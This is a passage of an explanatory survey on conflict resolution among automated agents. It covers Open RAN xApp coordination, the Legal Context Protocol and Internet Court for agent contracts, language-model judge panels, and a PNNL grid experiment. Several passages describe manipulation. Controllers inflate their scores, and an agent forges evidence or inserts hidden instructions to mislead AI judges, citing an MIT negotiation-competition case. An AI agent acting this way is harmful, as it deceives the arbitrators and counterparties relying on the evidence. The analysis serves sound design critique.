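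5. If both controllers still try to change the cell, the coordinator compares their priority values. It decides which action goes first, or which controller may proceed at all.
6. Afterwards, the coordinator looks for unwanted effects, works out which action caused them, and determines how to undo the damage and avoid a repeat.

Ordering the actions does not always resolve the conflict. If the coverage controller has priority and goes first, it sets high power, but the energy controller then sets low power, and the cell is left with the lower-priority controller's setting. When two controllers would give the same setting different values, the coordinator has to block one of them. Ordering is enough when the two changes are compatible but one must be complete before the other begins.

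The specification requires every controller to have a priority, which the designers set before the controller runs, but it does not cover how a coordinator uses that priority to resolve conflicts. It also leaves to later work most of the capabilities needed for steps 4 to 6, including the checks that would catch the antenna conflict. The 2021 specification is therefore most complete for conflicts that are visible in advance.

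Janz and colleagues recommend adding safeguards before and after the decision. In the slice example, norms would first set a maximum delay and a limit on radio capacity for each slice, and controllers could not propose anything outside those limits. A weighted calculation, based on each slice's revenue and the penalties for poor service, would then choose a single plan. The coordinator would test the plan on a digital twin before carrying it out. If the plan still caused trouble, the network would return to its last working configuration and alert a human operator.

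### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts in Open RAN

Open RAN is a way of building mobile networks that lets an operator combine radio equipment and software from different vendors. Its controllers include small applications called xApps, which run on a shared platform and adjust the radio network in near real time. These xApps may come from different companies and may not have been designed to work together.

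Engineers divide the conflicts between xApps on one platform into three kinds:

- In a direct conflict, two applications want different values for the same setting, such as a cell's transmit power.
- In an indirect conflict, one application changes a setting that another does not control, but the change affects a result that the other manages. For example, a coverage application changes an antenna's tilt, which affects how reliably phones pass from one cell to the next.
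- In an implicit conflict, the change has an unexpected effect on a result with no known link to that setting.

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) calls the official definitions incomplete and the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts particularly hard to understand. In its example of an implicit conflict, an energy-saving application and a load-balancing application together cause more failed handovers and a weak signal for many of the users who are moved to other cells.

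*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) draws a more practical distinction between indirect and implicit conflicts, based on its conflict detector's catalogue of known links between settings and results. A conflict is indirect if the harm follows a link in the catalogue, and implicit if it does not. The clash between antenna angle and power saving is therefore indirect for an operator that has recorded how power saving affects coverage, and implicit for one that has not. Once an operator has investigated an implicit conflict and recorded the link, it can check for that conflict in advance.

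Besides these three kinds of conflict, *COMIX* (2025) identifies conflicts between platforms that control neighbouring parts of the network and conflicts between layers, as when an xApp contradicts a policy set by an application above it.

Direct conflicts are the easiest to arbitrate, because both requests are visible to the coordinator. In a design from O-RAN SC, an open-source software project for these networks, an xApp can request guidance from a conflict manager before it changes a setting. The conflict manager is an arbitrator only if the platform also rejects changes that go against the guidance. Otherwise it is closer to an advising mediator.

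Testing applications before installation helps, but it doesn't remove the need for a coordinator. Cinemre (2025) notes that Open RAN specifications require offline training and validation, but conflicts can still arise as network conditions change. He proposes a scheduler that coordinates applications without retraining or jointly training them, which would suit an operator that buys applications from competing vendors. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes an earlier system, PACIFISTA, which runs applications in an isolated test environment and measures how severely they conflict. PACIFISTA can warn an operator about a bad pairing, but it does not arbitrate in detail between individual actions while the network is running.

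*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* tests how to handle a direct conflict between two applications after it has been detected. In a simulated network, a coverage application and an energy-saving application both ask to change a cell's transmit power. The detector reports the conflict to a triage step, which has to handle it while keeping the strength of the signal that phones receive within a limit. A natural benchmark for any such method is a fixed rule that coverage always wins. That rule would protect the signal with almost no computation, but it would also prevent energy savings at three in the morning, when the cell is nearly empty.

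### Who sets the priorities

When one company owns all the controllers, arbitration by priority has clear advantages. Comparing two priority values takes far less time than exchanging offers, which matters when a radio controller acts within a fraction of a second. The same conflict is resolved the same way every time, and an engineer can see why. If the coordinator controls access to the equipment, the losing controller cannot evade the decision, so there is no need for deposits or penalties.

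Unlike a fixed priority, weighted scores also give a controller a reason to exaggerate its needs. In the transmit power example, the energy controller could report scores of 27, 18 and 3 instead of 9, 6 and 1. With equal weights, low power would then win with 29 points against 25 for medium. One company's own controllers have little reason to do this, but a vendor might design an application to inflate its scores and win. Janz and colleagues recommend recording where such inputs come from and how much confidence they deserve.

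The main weakness of arbitration by priority is that goals are ranked before anyone knows the details of the dispute. Ranking coverage above energy lets users at the edge of a cell keep their signal while the operator pays for the electricity, whereas the reverse order saves the operator money but may cost those users their connection. Customers, unlike the controllers, have a stake in this choice, but they have no part in the procedure. ETSI's 2024 report warns that putting some intents first can harm the network's performance, and suggests that the system consult the intents' owners about priorities or weights.

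A single ranking also becomes harder to justify as the number of controllers grows. Twenty controllers form 190 pairs, and the ranking has to put every pair in an acceptable order in every situation. An operator may want to prioritize coverage over energy savings during the day and reverse that order at night, with emergency calls above both. Each exception adds a rule, and these rules can conflict with each other, as discussed in the section on shared computing.

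If the agents belong to different companies, there may be no one with the authority to rank them, and the companies must first agree on an arbitrator, as described in the next section. Janz and colleagues conclude that arbitration by a coordinator does not scale to many agents with conflicting preferences. They want operators to place AI management agents inside a management domain, a part of the network with a single authority, so that the domain's existing rules can settle most conflicts. They also criticise an IETF proposal for such agents because it defines how the agents communicate but includes almost nothing about what happens when they conflict.

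Janz and colleagues suggest negotiation or markets for conflicts between domains. A market can divide a scarce resource without anyone ranking the users, but it does not help when the dispute is about goals. They cite a 2026 preprint, co-written by one of them, on markets for computing services. If the services depend on each other in a simple, tree-like way, a market can match the best central plan, and nobody gains by misstating what a service is worth to them. With more complex dependencies, prices may never settle. The proof covers only a single round of trading, whereas network controllers interact repeatedly and can learn to manipulate later rounds.

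## Arbitration of agents' contracts: the Legal Context Protocol and Internet Court

Companies whose agents trade with each other do best to agree on an arbitrator before a dispute arises. Two projects launched in the summer of 2026 let agents make that agreement part of a purchase. The Legal Context Protocol records a contract's terms so that human arbitrators and courts can apply them later. Internet Court holds the payment and lets a panel of language models decide who gets it.

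Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent pays $8,000 for 10,000 labelled photographs of machine parts to train a program that spots faults. The seller's terms promise that at least 95% of the labels are correct. The buyer's agent checks 200 photographs, finds 30 wrong labels and asks for a refund. Chance can hardly explain that many errors, since a dataset with 95% correct labels would produce about ten in such a sample. The seller's agent denies that the dataset is defective, replying that the buyer counted scratched parts as faulty, while the seller's staff counted only cracked ones. The agents therefore disagree about what makes a label correct.

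### Terms with a fingerprint

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that has administered disputes since 1926, launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. Its partner was Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that works with the legal industry. People who make a deal usually leave messages, drafts and a signed copy. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* argues that agents making millions of deals a day may leave partial or inconsistent records, or none.

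Each seller puts a small file at a fixed location on its website so that agents can find it. The file gives the address of the seller's terms. *The Standard*, a draft of the Legal Context Protocol's core rules, requires no other entry in the file. The terms must be a separate file that an agent can download and keep, not part of a web page that may change.

A seller can also publish a fingerprint of the terms, which is a string of 64 characters that a standard formula called SHA-256 computes from a document of any length. The same document always gives the same string, but changing "95%" to "90%" gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same fingerprint.

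For the photographs, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The buyer's agent finds the seller's file and reads the terms.
2. The seller's agent offers the dataset for $8,000 and includes the fingerprint in its offer.
3. The buyer's agent downloads the terms again, computes their fingerprint and compares the two. If they differ, it stops.
4. It checks the terms against its principal's policy and, if the seller requires it, signs them.
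5. It saves a copy and pays. The receipt repeats the fingerprint.

Agent Legal Context, a draft of the technical steps, puts the check immediately before payment, so it catches any change since the agent first read the terms. If the seller later claims to have promised only 90%, an arbitrator can compute the fingerprint of the buyer's copy and compare it with the one on the receipt. Someone must still have the file, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its fingerprint.

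The protocol has four levels, and a seller can choose the one that suits the size of the deal.

| Level | What the seller provides | What the buyer can show later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The address of the terms | Only its own copy, which the seller can dispute |
| 2 | A fingerprint | The exact wording on offer |
| 3 | A requirement to sign | Which signing key accepted that wording, and when |
| 4 | A dispute procedure and contacts | Where to take a complaint |

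A seller can therefore use the protocol without providing the fingerprint that the AAA's announcement presents as central to it. Sellers are also free not to use the protocol. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm that discloses possible investments in the field, points out that sellers take on the burden of using it immediately but benefit only in the occasional dispute. It also notes that OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which run major payment protocols for agents, were not among the founding contributors and could add a similar record of their own.

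### Choosing the law and the forum

The governing law determines, for example, how long the buyer has to complain and what the seller owes if the data is bad. The forum is the court or arbitration body that hears the case. In a worked example in *Appendix A* of the Legal Context Protocol, a seller names the AAA's commercial arbitration rules and New York. The buyer has given its agent a list of acceptable countries and arbitration bodies, and the agent signs only if the seller's choices are on it. The same policy lets the agent sign alone below $10,000 and requires human approval above that amount, so the example's $25,000 commitment goes to a person.

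In practice, the seller writes the file. Although the AAA describes the law and forum as the parties' choice, the buyer's agent can only accept the seller's terms or buy elsewhere, unless the two sides negotiate private terms. In the AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, its president, Bridget McCormack, explains that sellers may leave out a dispute clause, although she advises them to include one. Without one, the buyer would have to go to an ordinary court, and the parties might first have to argue about which country's.

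The AAA has a financial interest in the standard, since it charges fees to administer arbitrations and helps run a standard that directs agents towards arbitration. McCormack answers that a nonprofit with no stake in the volume of transactions is a credible convener. The buyer's policy in the worked example also accepts two rival arbitration bodies, and the founders plan to hand the standard to a neutral foundation.

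### What the fingerprint leaves undecided

The protocol only proves what the parties agreed to, and the AAA acknowledges that this does not make the agreement enforceable. In the dispute over the photographs, the fingerprint proves that the seller promised 95% correct labels, but the terms did not define what counts as a fault. In *ADRP*, a proposal for handling disputes between agents, Stone (2026) similarly warns against treating valid cryptographic proof as evidence that a party did what it promised.

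It can also be unclear whether the buyer agreed to the terms. In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract without any person reviewing it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably make binding purchases for their users. But section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law, so it does not establish that the buyer accepted every clause.

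The Legal Context Protocol's *Examples* treat an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead as having consented. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), however, a US federal appeals court refused to hold an online customer to an arbitration clause in terms that the shop's website linked to, because the link alone did not give him enough notice. It is harder to claim lack of notice when an agent has downloaded and checked the terms, but the buyer may reply that none of its employees saw them. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* calls this the difficult part, because it is unclear how much of such a deal reflects the principal's assent and how much reflects discretion it left to the agent. A signature made under a written policy is therefore better evidence of consent than a purchase alone.

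### When an agent exceeds its authority

Suppose a configuration error causes the purchasing agent to sign a $25,000 order without the human approval its policy requires. When the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine published *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), courts had not yet applied the law of agency to autonomous AI systems, so the result is uncertain. A court could reason in two ways.

It could treat the program as a tool. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, takes this view of computer programs. The company gave the tool its signing key, so the order counts as the company's own act, and the company bears the cost of its configuration error.

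Alternatively, the court could apply the rules for a human employee by analogy. The order would then bind the company if it had authorised the order or had led the seller to believe that the agent had authority. The order would also bind the company if it approved the order afterwards (ratification). For example, if the company finds out about the mistake and trains its program on the photographs anyway, it will struggle to argue that it never bought them.

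In McCormack's example of how far ratification might go, a manufacturer's misconfigured agent makes 12,000 deals over a weekend, accepting a clause that requires the company to cover claims against its suppliers, even claims the suppliers caused. On Monday the company accepts the goods and pays the invoices as usual. By the time anyone notices the clause, McCormack argues, the company has ratified most of the deals. This may go too far, because under the *Restatement* a principal generally has to know the important facts before it can ratify. Her conclusion therefore depends on whether a company counts as knowing a term that only its software has processed. Ballard Spahr's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) more cautiously lists ratification as a doctrine that could bind companies to their agents' contracts.

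The protocol's signature shows which key signed, but not whether the agent stayed within its instructions. The buyer's written policy, or a signed spending limit from a separate payment system, can help show that. A buyer that wants to escape a deal has little reason to produce such records if they prove that the agent had authority. *Appendix A* leaves the policy with the buyer, so a seller that wants proof of the agent's authority should ask for it before the sale.

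The buyer may also want to hold the firm that supplied the faulty agent responsible. In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) ask who is liable when an agent acts outside its scope. They describe a chain of delegation from an organisation to an employee, an agent and perhaps further agents, in which every link needs authority. The seller's arbitration clause binds only those who agreed to it. An arbitrator can order the buyer to pay the seller, but the buyer would normally need a separate claim against the supplier to recover its loss.

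### From an award to a payment

In the dispute over the photographs, the buyer files a complaint with the body named in the terms. A human arbitrator first uses the fingerprint to confirm the wording of the terms, then hears evidence on the labels. An expert might testify that buyers in this trade normally count a scratched part as sound, in which case the seller would win. If the evidence favours the buyer, the arbitrator could order a full refund or award only the cost of correcting the labels, perhaps $2,500.

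If the seller refuses to pay, the buyer can take the award to a court in a country where the seller has money or property. Under the New York Convention, the court may refuse to enforce the award only on limited grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, a party that had no proper chance to present its case, an arbitrator who exceeded the agreed powers, or a conflict with the country's public policy. The court cannot refuse just because the arbitrator misjudged the scratches. Agent Legal Context presents enforcement by courts as the main advantage of institutional arbitration over decisions made by software.

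An agent's lack of authority can prevent arbitration. In *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that an arbitrator normally decides whether a contract as a whole is valid, even though the arbitration clause is part of that contract. But the Court left open who decides when someone argues that no contract was ever made because the signer had no authority. If the buyer makes this argument about the $25,000 order, a court may have to rule on it before arbitration can go ahead.

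Cost is another obstacle. If an arbitrator charges $400 an hour and the case takes 15 hours, the fee is $6,000, three-quarters of the price of the photographs. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* says formal dispute resolution costs too much for large numbers of small purchases. It suggests checking the goods before the payment goes through, and lists escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller has performed, as an option for larger commitments. Automation could reduce the arbitrator's fee. The AAA has an AI arbitrator, but Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) describes it as a tool for two-party construction cases with only documents as evidence.

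### How Internet Court decides

Internet Court is built around escrow. According to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched it as an open standard in July 2026. GenLayer is a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, on which language models can vote on questions that need judgment. The project's own instructions for agents, in Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026), describe a March version that ran on a test network with play money, so details of the July standard may differ.

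The buyer of the photographs would use it like this:

1. Its agent creates an agreement and puts $8,000 in escrow. The agreement contains a statement for the judges to assess, guidelines for assessing it, and a description of the evidence each side may submit.
2. The seller's agent accepts the agreement and delivers the photographs.
3. Either agent can propose who should get the money. If the other agrees, the case is over and no judge is needed.
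4. If they disagree, either agent can open a dispute. Each then submits its evidence once, in plain text.
5. A panel of language models finds that the evidence supports the statement, contradicts it, or is insufficient.
6. The winning agent withdraws the money.

The escrow makes enforcement simple. The seller has not yet received the money, so it cannot refuse to return it, and the buyer does not have to find the seller's bank account or know its real name. But the court can award only what is in escrow. If the bad labels spoil a training run that cost $30,000, the buyer has to pursue that loss elsewhere.

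The agents have to word the statement carefully because a verdict that supports it gives the money to the agent that created the agreement. The instructions offer "The delivered dataset contains at least 10,000 labeled examples with >95% accuracy" as a good statement, which works if the seller creates the agreement. If the buyer created the agreement with the same statement, it would get its money back when the dataset was good and lose it when the dataset was bad. The buyer needs the opposite statement, that fewer than 95% of the labels are correct.

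The instructions show only the agreement's creator making a deposit. When the creator is the buyer, the deposit is the purchase price, and when it is the seller, the deposit is a guarantee that the buyer can claim if the goods are bad.

| Judges' finding | Buyer created the agreement | Seller created the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset is defective | Buyer gets the price back | Buyer gets the seller's deposit |
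| The dataset meets the promise | Seller gets the price | Seller gets its deposit back |
| The evidence is insufficient | Buyer gets the price back | Seller gets its deposit back |

The last row gives the creator an advantage. Under the sample guidelines in the instructions, judges should lean towards "undetermined" when the evidence is ambiguous. Neither party is then supposed to prevail, but the creator gets all the money. In the dispute over scratches, the buyer could recover $8,000 and keep a copy of the photographs, so its agent would gain by leaving the definition of a fault unclear. The seller's agent should insist on a precise definition, or on different guidelines, before it accepts.

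This version of Internet Court has to award all the money to one side. If correcting the labels would cost $2,500, a refund of that amount might be fairer than either possible verdict, and a human arbitrator could order it. The agents could still agree on a partial refund and arrange it themselves, but the buyer's agent would have a stronger bargaining position if unclear evidence counted in its favour.

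The judges also have little evidence. Agents cannot submit files or links, and the sample agreement limits each side to 10,000 characters, so the judges never see the 10,000 photographs. They read only each agent's account of them, and either agent could invent its test results. An agreement could require a test by an independent laboratory, but the judges would still need a way to know that an agent had copied the result honestly.

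### Five judges and their shared mistakes

In GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, the network randomly selects five computers, called validators, to handle a case. One acts as leader and proposes a result, which the other four assess. The validators run different AI models and judge separately. A majority can accept a result.

GenLayer justifies this design with Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and the judges make their errors independently, a majority is more reliable than any one judge, and larger panels are more reliable still.

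Suppose each of five judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All five are right in about 33% of cases (0.8⁵), exactly four in 41%, and exactly three in 20%, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. If their errors coincide in half of all cases and are independent in the rest, the majority is right about 87% of the time.

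Using different models does not guarantee independent errors, because companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The test used exam-style questions rather than contract disputes, so the 60% cannot be converted into an error rate for Internet Court. Still, correlated errors make 94% look optimistic for judges that are each right 80% of the time.

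GenLayer's procedure can also weaken the validators' independence, because the leader proposes a result before the others assess it. If models tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown, the other validators can approve the leader's mistake. The risk would be lower if every validator reached a verdict before seeing the leader's.

Manipulated evidence is more dangerous, because every judge reads the same text. The seller's agent could forge a laboratory report or insert hidden instructions, as the agent Inject+Voss did in the MIT negotiation competition. If the manipulation makes each judge more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem works in reverse, and adding judges makes the majority less reliable. For example, if a forgery leaves each judge with a 40% chance of reaching the right verdict, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%, even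 if the judges' errors are independent.

This limits how much an appeal can help. Anyone can challenge a GenLayer result during a set period, and each appeal enlarges the panel. Under GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, the challenger must post a bond, a deposit that discourages frivolous appeals. New validators join the original ones and first decide whether the case should be re-evaluated. An earlier version of the page says a new leader then re-evaluates it. A larger panel can correct a result that came from happening to draw three bad judges out of five. But if a forged report misled the first panel, a larger one that reads only the same report will probably make the same mistake. The losing agent needs a chance to expose the forgery with new evidence, but Internet Court's March instructions allow each side only one submission.

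The money also has to stay in escrow while an appeal is possible. GenLayer treats a result as final only after the challenge period ends. Internet Court keeps its escrow on a different blockchain and lets the winner withdraw the money once a verdict arrives there. An appeal therefore protects the loser only if the verdict is sent to that blockchain after it becomes final.

GenLayer promises decisions "in seconds, not months" in its promotional material, citing an average of 344 days in traditional courts. This compares the time models take to vote with the length of an entire lawsuit. Agents in Internet Court also need time to gather evidence, and the sample agreement gives them a day. The promise is also only about speed. Researchers could measure accuracy by mislabeling a known share of a dataset, letting agents argue about it and checking how often the panel ruled correctly. They could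 then repeat the test with forged reports from one side.

### Paying human jurors to agree

Kleros, an older blockchain project, also decides disputes over money in escrow, but its jurors are people. They deposit tokens for a chance to serve, and the system draws jurors at random, with better odds for larger deposits. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee and receive part of the minority's deposits.

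The designers reason that jurors who cannot coordinate will look for the answer that others are most likely to choose, and that the truth is usually the most obvious candidate. If jurors expect one another to judge honestly, each has an incentive to do the same. But because the system rewards agreement, it can work against a juror who has noticed something the others missed.

Suppose a juror earns $10 for voting with the majority and loses $20 for voting against it. She has noticed that the buyer's test report is forged, but she thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will believe it. If she votes for the seller, she has a 30% chance of earning $10 and a 70% chance of losing $20, an average loss of $11. If she votes for the buyer, she earns $1 on average, so she does better by endorsing the forgery. Kleros allows appeals to larger juries, so her calculation changes if she expects someone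 to expose the forgery on appeal.

Human jurors might make more varied mistakes than language models, because they differ in knowledge and experience. They lose that advantage if they paste the evidence into the same chatbot and vote as it suggests, and they would be tempted to do so in an $8,000 dispute with a $10 fee.

### Verdicts that a court would recognise

An Internet Court verdict takes effect because software controls the escrowed money. If the escrow is too small to cover the loss, it also matters whether a national court would treat the verdict as an arbitral award. French law, for instance, allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator in a domestic case, which rules out a panel of language models.

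A human arbitrator can make an outside verdict enforceable by adopting it in a formal award. In a rent dispute in Mexico, which Maxime Chevalier described on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog in 2022, an arbitrator put the question to Kleros's jurors and wrote their answer into an award that a Mexican court enforced. The landlord and tenant had agreed to this procedure in their contract. An arbitrator could adopt an AI panel's verdict in the same way, though a party might object that the arbitrator had delegated a decision the parties expected a person to make.

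Companies could also use the two systems together. The Legal Context Protocol lets a seller name any dispute procedure, so the seller's terms could send claims up to the amount in escrow to Internet Court and larger ones to a human arbitrator. For the photographs, the buyer could seek its $8,000 from the AI panel and claim the $30,000 for the training run in arbitration. The terms would have to state whether the arbitrator must accept the panel's finding about the labels. If so, a mistake by the panel in the cheaper procedure could also decide the $30,000 claim.

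## One dispute under three procedures: the power-grid experiment

The cases so far differ in their agents, stakes and rules, so their results cannot show which procedure works best. In April 2026, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy lab, published a more direct comparison. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* has the same two agents settle one dispute over generators and batteries in three ways: by bargaining, through a mediator and with a formula.

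Electric utilities run local grids with software applications that have different aims. One may try to cut costs while another keeps energy in reserve for a power cut, and both may send instructions to the same battery. In *App Deconfliction* (2023), Reiman, Poudel and colleagues proposed sending every instruction through a common step that resolves conflicts before anything reaches the equipment. The 2026 experiment gives each application a language-model agent to represent it at that step.

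### Two agents with opposite plans

The simulated grid has two diesel generators, two batteries and three solar installations. The agents agree about the solar power. The generators can supply up to 0.6 megawatts (MW) in total. The batteries can supply 0.3375 MW or charge at the same rate, which the researchers write as −0.3375.

The experiment covers one evening hour when electricity from the wider grid costs more than the day's average. The cost agent proposes full diesel power and full battery discharge (0.6, 0.3375) to reduce purchases from the grid. The resilience agent proposes no diesel power and battery charging (0, −0.3375) to save fuel and fill the batteries. The midpoint between the two proposals is (0.3, 0).

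The agents have different priorities, which leaves room for a trade. The resilience agent minimizes the sum of the two numbers, so a megawatt of diesel power counts the same as a megawatt from the batteries. The cost agent saves more with a megawatt from the batteries than with a megawatt of diesel power. The midpoint is therefore not Pareto efficient, because at (0, 0.3) the total is still 0.3 MW, so the resilience agent is no worse off, and the cost agent saves more.

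### What each agent reveals

Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each had one tool that calculated its ideal settings and another that calculated a compromise. For the second tool, the agent chose how flexible to be, from 0 to 1, and the tool searched for settings that were closer to the latest proposal and did the least damage to the agent's own goal. The agents kept their goals' formulas and their reasoning private, and shared only their proposed settings and a short public message.

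- **Bargaining.** The agents send their offers and reasons straight to each other. Each can learn about the other's priorities from what it concedes.
- **Mediation.** The agents send their proposals to a mediator, which is another language-model agent. It gives more weight to the agent that has been more flexible and returns a compromise, which the agents may refuse. It sees what the agents ask for but not what each setting is worth to them.
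- **Formula.** A fixed calculation replaces the mediator and uses only the proposed settings. If the agents have not agreed after ten rounds, the last result takes effect anyway.

The formula is therefore closer to arbitration than to mediation, because the agents can influence the result but cannot refuse it.

In one exchange from the mediated version, the cost agent opened with its ideal settings, and the mediator replied with the midpoint. The cost agent then offered 0.336 MW of diesel power and 0.315 MW from the batteries. It had moved 88% of the way to the midpoint on diesel but only 7% on the batteries, which mattered more to it.

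### Working the formula

The first result is the plain average of the two opening offers, which is the midpoint. In each later round, the formula gives each agent a weight:

weight = distance from the agent's opening offer to the last centre ÷ distance from its current offer to the last centre

The new centre is the average of the current offers, using these weights. An agent that moves closer to the centre gets a larger weight. If an agent proposes exactly the last centre, its weight becomes infinite and the procedure ends there.

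Suppose the cost agent moves to (0.2, 0.3) and the resilience agent moves to (0, −0.2). Distances are measured in a straight line on a chart with diesel on one axis and batteries on the other.

| | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offer | (0.6, 0.3375) | (0, −0.3375) |
| Distance to the midpoint | 0.452 | 0.452 |
| New offer | (0.2, 0.3) | (0, −0.2) |
| Distance to the midpoint | 0.316 | 0.361 |
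| Weight | 1.428 | 1.252 |

The new centre is then:

diesel = (1.428 × 0.2 + 1.252 × 0) ÷ (1.428 + 1.252) ≈ 0.107

batteries = (1.428 × 0.3 − 1.252 × 0.2) ÷ (1.428 + 1.252) ≈ 0.066

The total has fallen from 0.3 to 0.173 MW, which is better for the resilience agent. The cost agent has lost 0.193 MW of diesel power and gained 0.066 MW from the batteries. It benefits overall if a megawatt from the batteries saves it at least three times as much as a megawatt of diesel power.

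### What an agent gains by conceding

The formula gives a larger weight to an agent that concedes more, but the weights have no effect when two agents disagree about only one quantity.

Suppose the agents disagree only about the batteries. The cost agent opens at 0.3375 and the resilience agent at −0.3375, so the centre is 0. The cost agent then makes a large concession, to 0.1, while the resilience agent doesn't move. The cost agent's weight is 3.375 and the resilience agent's is 1, so their weighted offers are 3.375 × 0.1 = 0.3375 and −0.3375. These add up to 0, so the centre stays at 0.

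This happens whatever the agents offer, as long as neither crosses the centre. Each agent's pull on the centre is its weight multiplied by its distance from the centre. Because the weight is the opening distance divided by the current distance, the pull always equals the opening distance. Both agents opened equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides, so their pulls cancel. If the cost agent crossed, offering −0.1 while the resilience agent offered −0.2, both would pull the same way and the centre would move to about −0.133.

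With two quantities, each agent can change the direction of its pull, but still not its strength. The cost agent gives up most of its diesel power and little of its battery power, which turns its pull towards discharging the batteries and away from running the generators. If it conceded evenly on both, the direction would stay the same and it would gain nothing.

Reiman and Mukherjee (2026), in *From Modular ADMS to Plug-and-Play Ops*, describe this kind of trade as the purpose of the procedure, which they call the weighted consensus game. Each application should accept the group's value on settings that hardly affect it and hold out for its own value on those that matter to it. Reiman, Sadnan and colleagues (2024) introduced the game in *Game Theoretic Orchestration for Cooperation among Power Distribution System Applications*, but calculated the weights differently. The researchers changed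 the calculation for the 2026 experiment to suit agents that reason by rules of thumb.

The new weights do not guarantee that an agent gains by conceding. In the worked example, suppose the resilience agent had kept its opening offer of (0, −0.3375) while the cost agent moved to (0.2, 0.3). The centre would have been about (0.118, 0.037), for a total of 0.155 MW, which is better for the resilience agent than the 0.173 MW it got by conceding. Later rounds might have reversed this small advantage.

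An earlier mediator had a similar weakness. *Application Deconfliction Characterization and Alternatives Analysis* (Reiman, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) tested it on two programs that did not use language models. A decarbonization program used batteries to reduce imports from the wider grid, while a resilience program tried to keep the batteries charged. The mediator suggested a compromise and used penalties and compensation to encourage the programs to accept it. Each program's score is 0 if it did as well as it would have without any batteries, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with sole control of them.

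| Which programs were flexible | Decarbonization | Resilience | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.01 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Decarbonization only | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The average score was highest when both programs were flexible. But when the decarbonization program was flexible, the resilience program scored 0.54 if it refused to compromise and only 0.35 if it was flexible too. A vendor that cared only about its own program's score would have had a reason to make it stubborn. The 2026 experiment did not test a stubborn agent against a flexible one.

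Reiman and Mukherjee mention two other drawbacks of the weighted consensus game. To play it well, an application has to solve a difficult calculation, especially if it tries to predict the others' moves, and the game takes many rounds to settle. They also present a faster, single-round game. Each application submits the direction in which it would like to move the settings. The mediator scales these directions to equal strength, adds them, and moves the settings as far in the combined direction as the equipment allows. In this game, an application that guesses the others' priorities may gain an unfair advantage by misstating its own.

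### Results of the 20 trials

The researchers ran each procedure 20 times. They scored each outcome from 0, the worst possible result for an agent, to 1, the best. The table shows the averages.

| Procedure | Cost agent | Resilience agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Formula | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Midpoint, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

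All three procedures beat the midpoint on both scores, although mediation beat it by only 0.01 for the cost agent. Both agents scored higher under bargaining than under the formula. Compared with mediation, bargaining gave the cost agent 0.16 more and the resilience agent 0.03 less.

Some of these differences could be due to chance, since a language model may act differently in each trial. If single results typically differed from their average by 0.1, two averages of 20 trials would often differ by about 0.03 by chance. Bargaining's lead of 0.04 over the formula would then be uncertain, but its lead of 0.16 over mediation for the cost agent would not.

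The researchers also picked one trial of each procedure at random and described it in detail. The bargaining agents agreed after 5 rounds to run no diesel and discharge the batteries at 0.235 MW. The mediated agents took 9 rounds. The agents using the formula had not agreed after 10 rounds. By then, the resilience agent had lowered its flexibility from 0.3 to 0.02 because it would not let the batteries go from charging to discharging. One trial of each is too few to show which procedure is usually faster.

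### Did structure make the results fairer?

The researchers conclude that adding structure, first with a mediator and then with a formula, makes results fairer and more consistent but less efficient, though the averages support only part of this conclusion.

The averages allow a rough estimate of how much efficiency was lost. The researchers report that bargaining outcomes were close to Pareto efficient, which here means running no diesel until the batteries are at full discharge. A resilience score of 0.60 corresponds to a total of about 0.17 MW, so the batteries must have discharged at about that rate on average under bargaining.

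Going from full charging to that rate is a change of 0.51 MW, which was worth 0.67 points to the cost agent. At the same value per megawatt, the remaining 0.165 MW of battery power would be worth another 0.22 points. That leaves about 0.11 points for the 0.6 MW of diesel, so a megawatt from the batteries was worth roughly seven times as much to the cost agent as a megawatt from diesel.

With that ratio, an efficient settlement would have given the cost agent about 0.62, instead of the 0.51 it got from mediation, while keeping the resilience agent at 0.63. Compared with the formula's result, an efficient settlement would have given the cost agent about 0.74 instead of 0.63, while keeping the resilience agent at 0.56. Both procedures therefore left the cost agent about 0.11 short, probably by running some diesel when the batteries could have supplied the power. By this estimate, the formula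 lost no more efficiency than the mediator, even though it has more structure.

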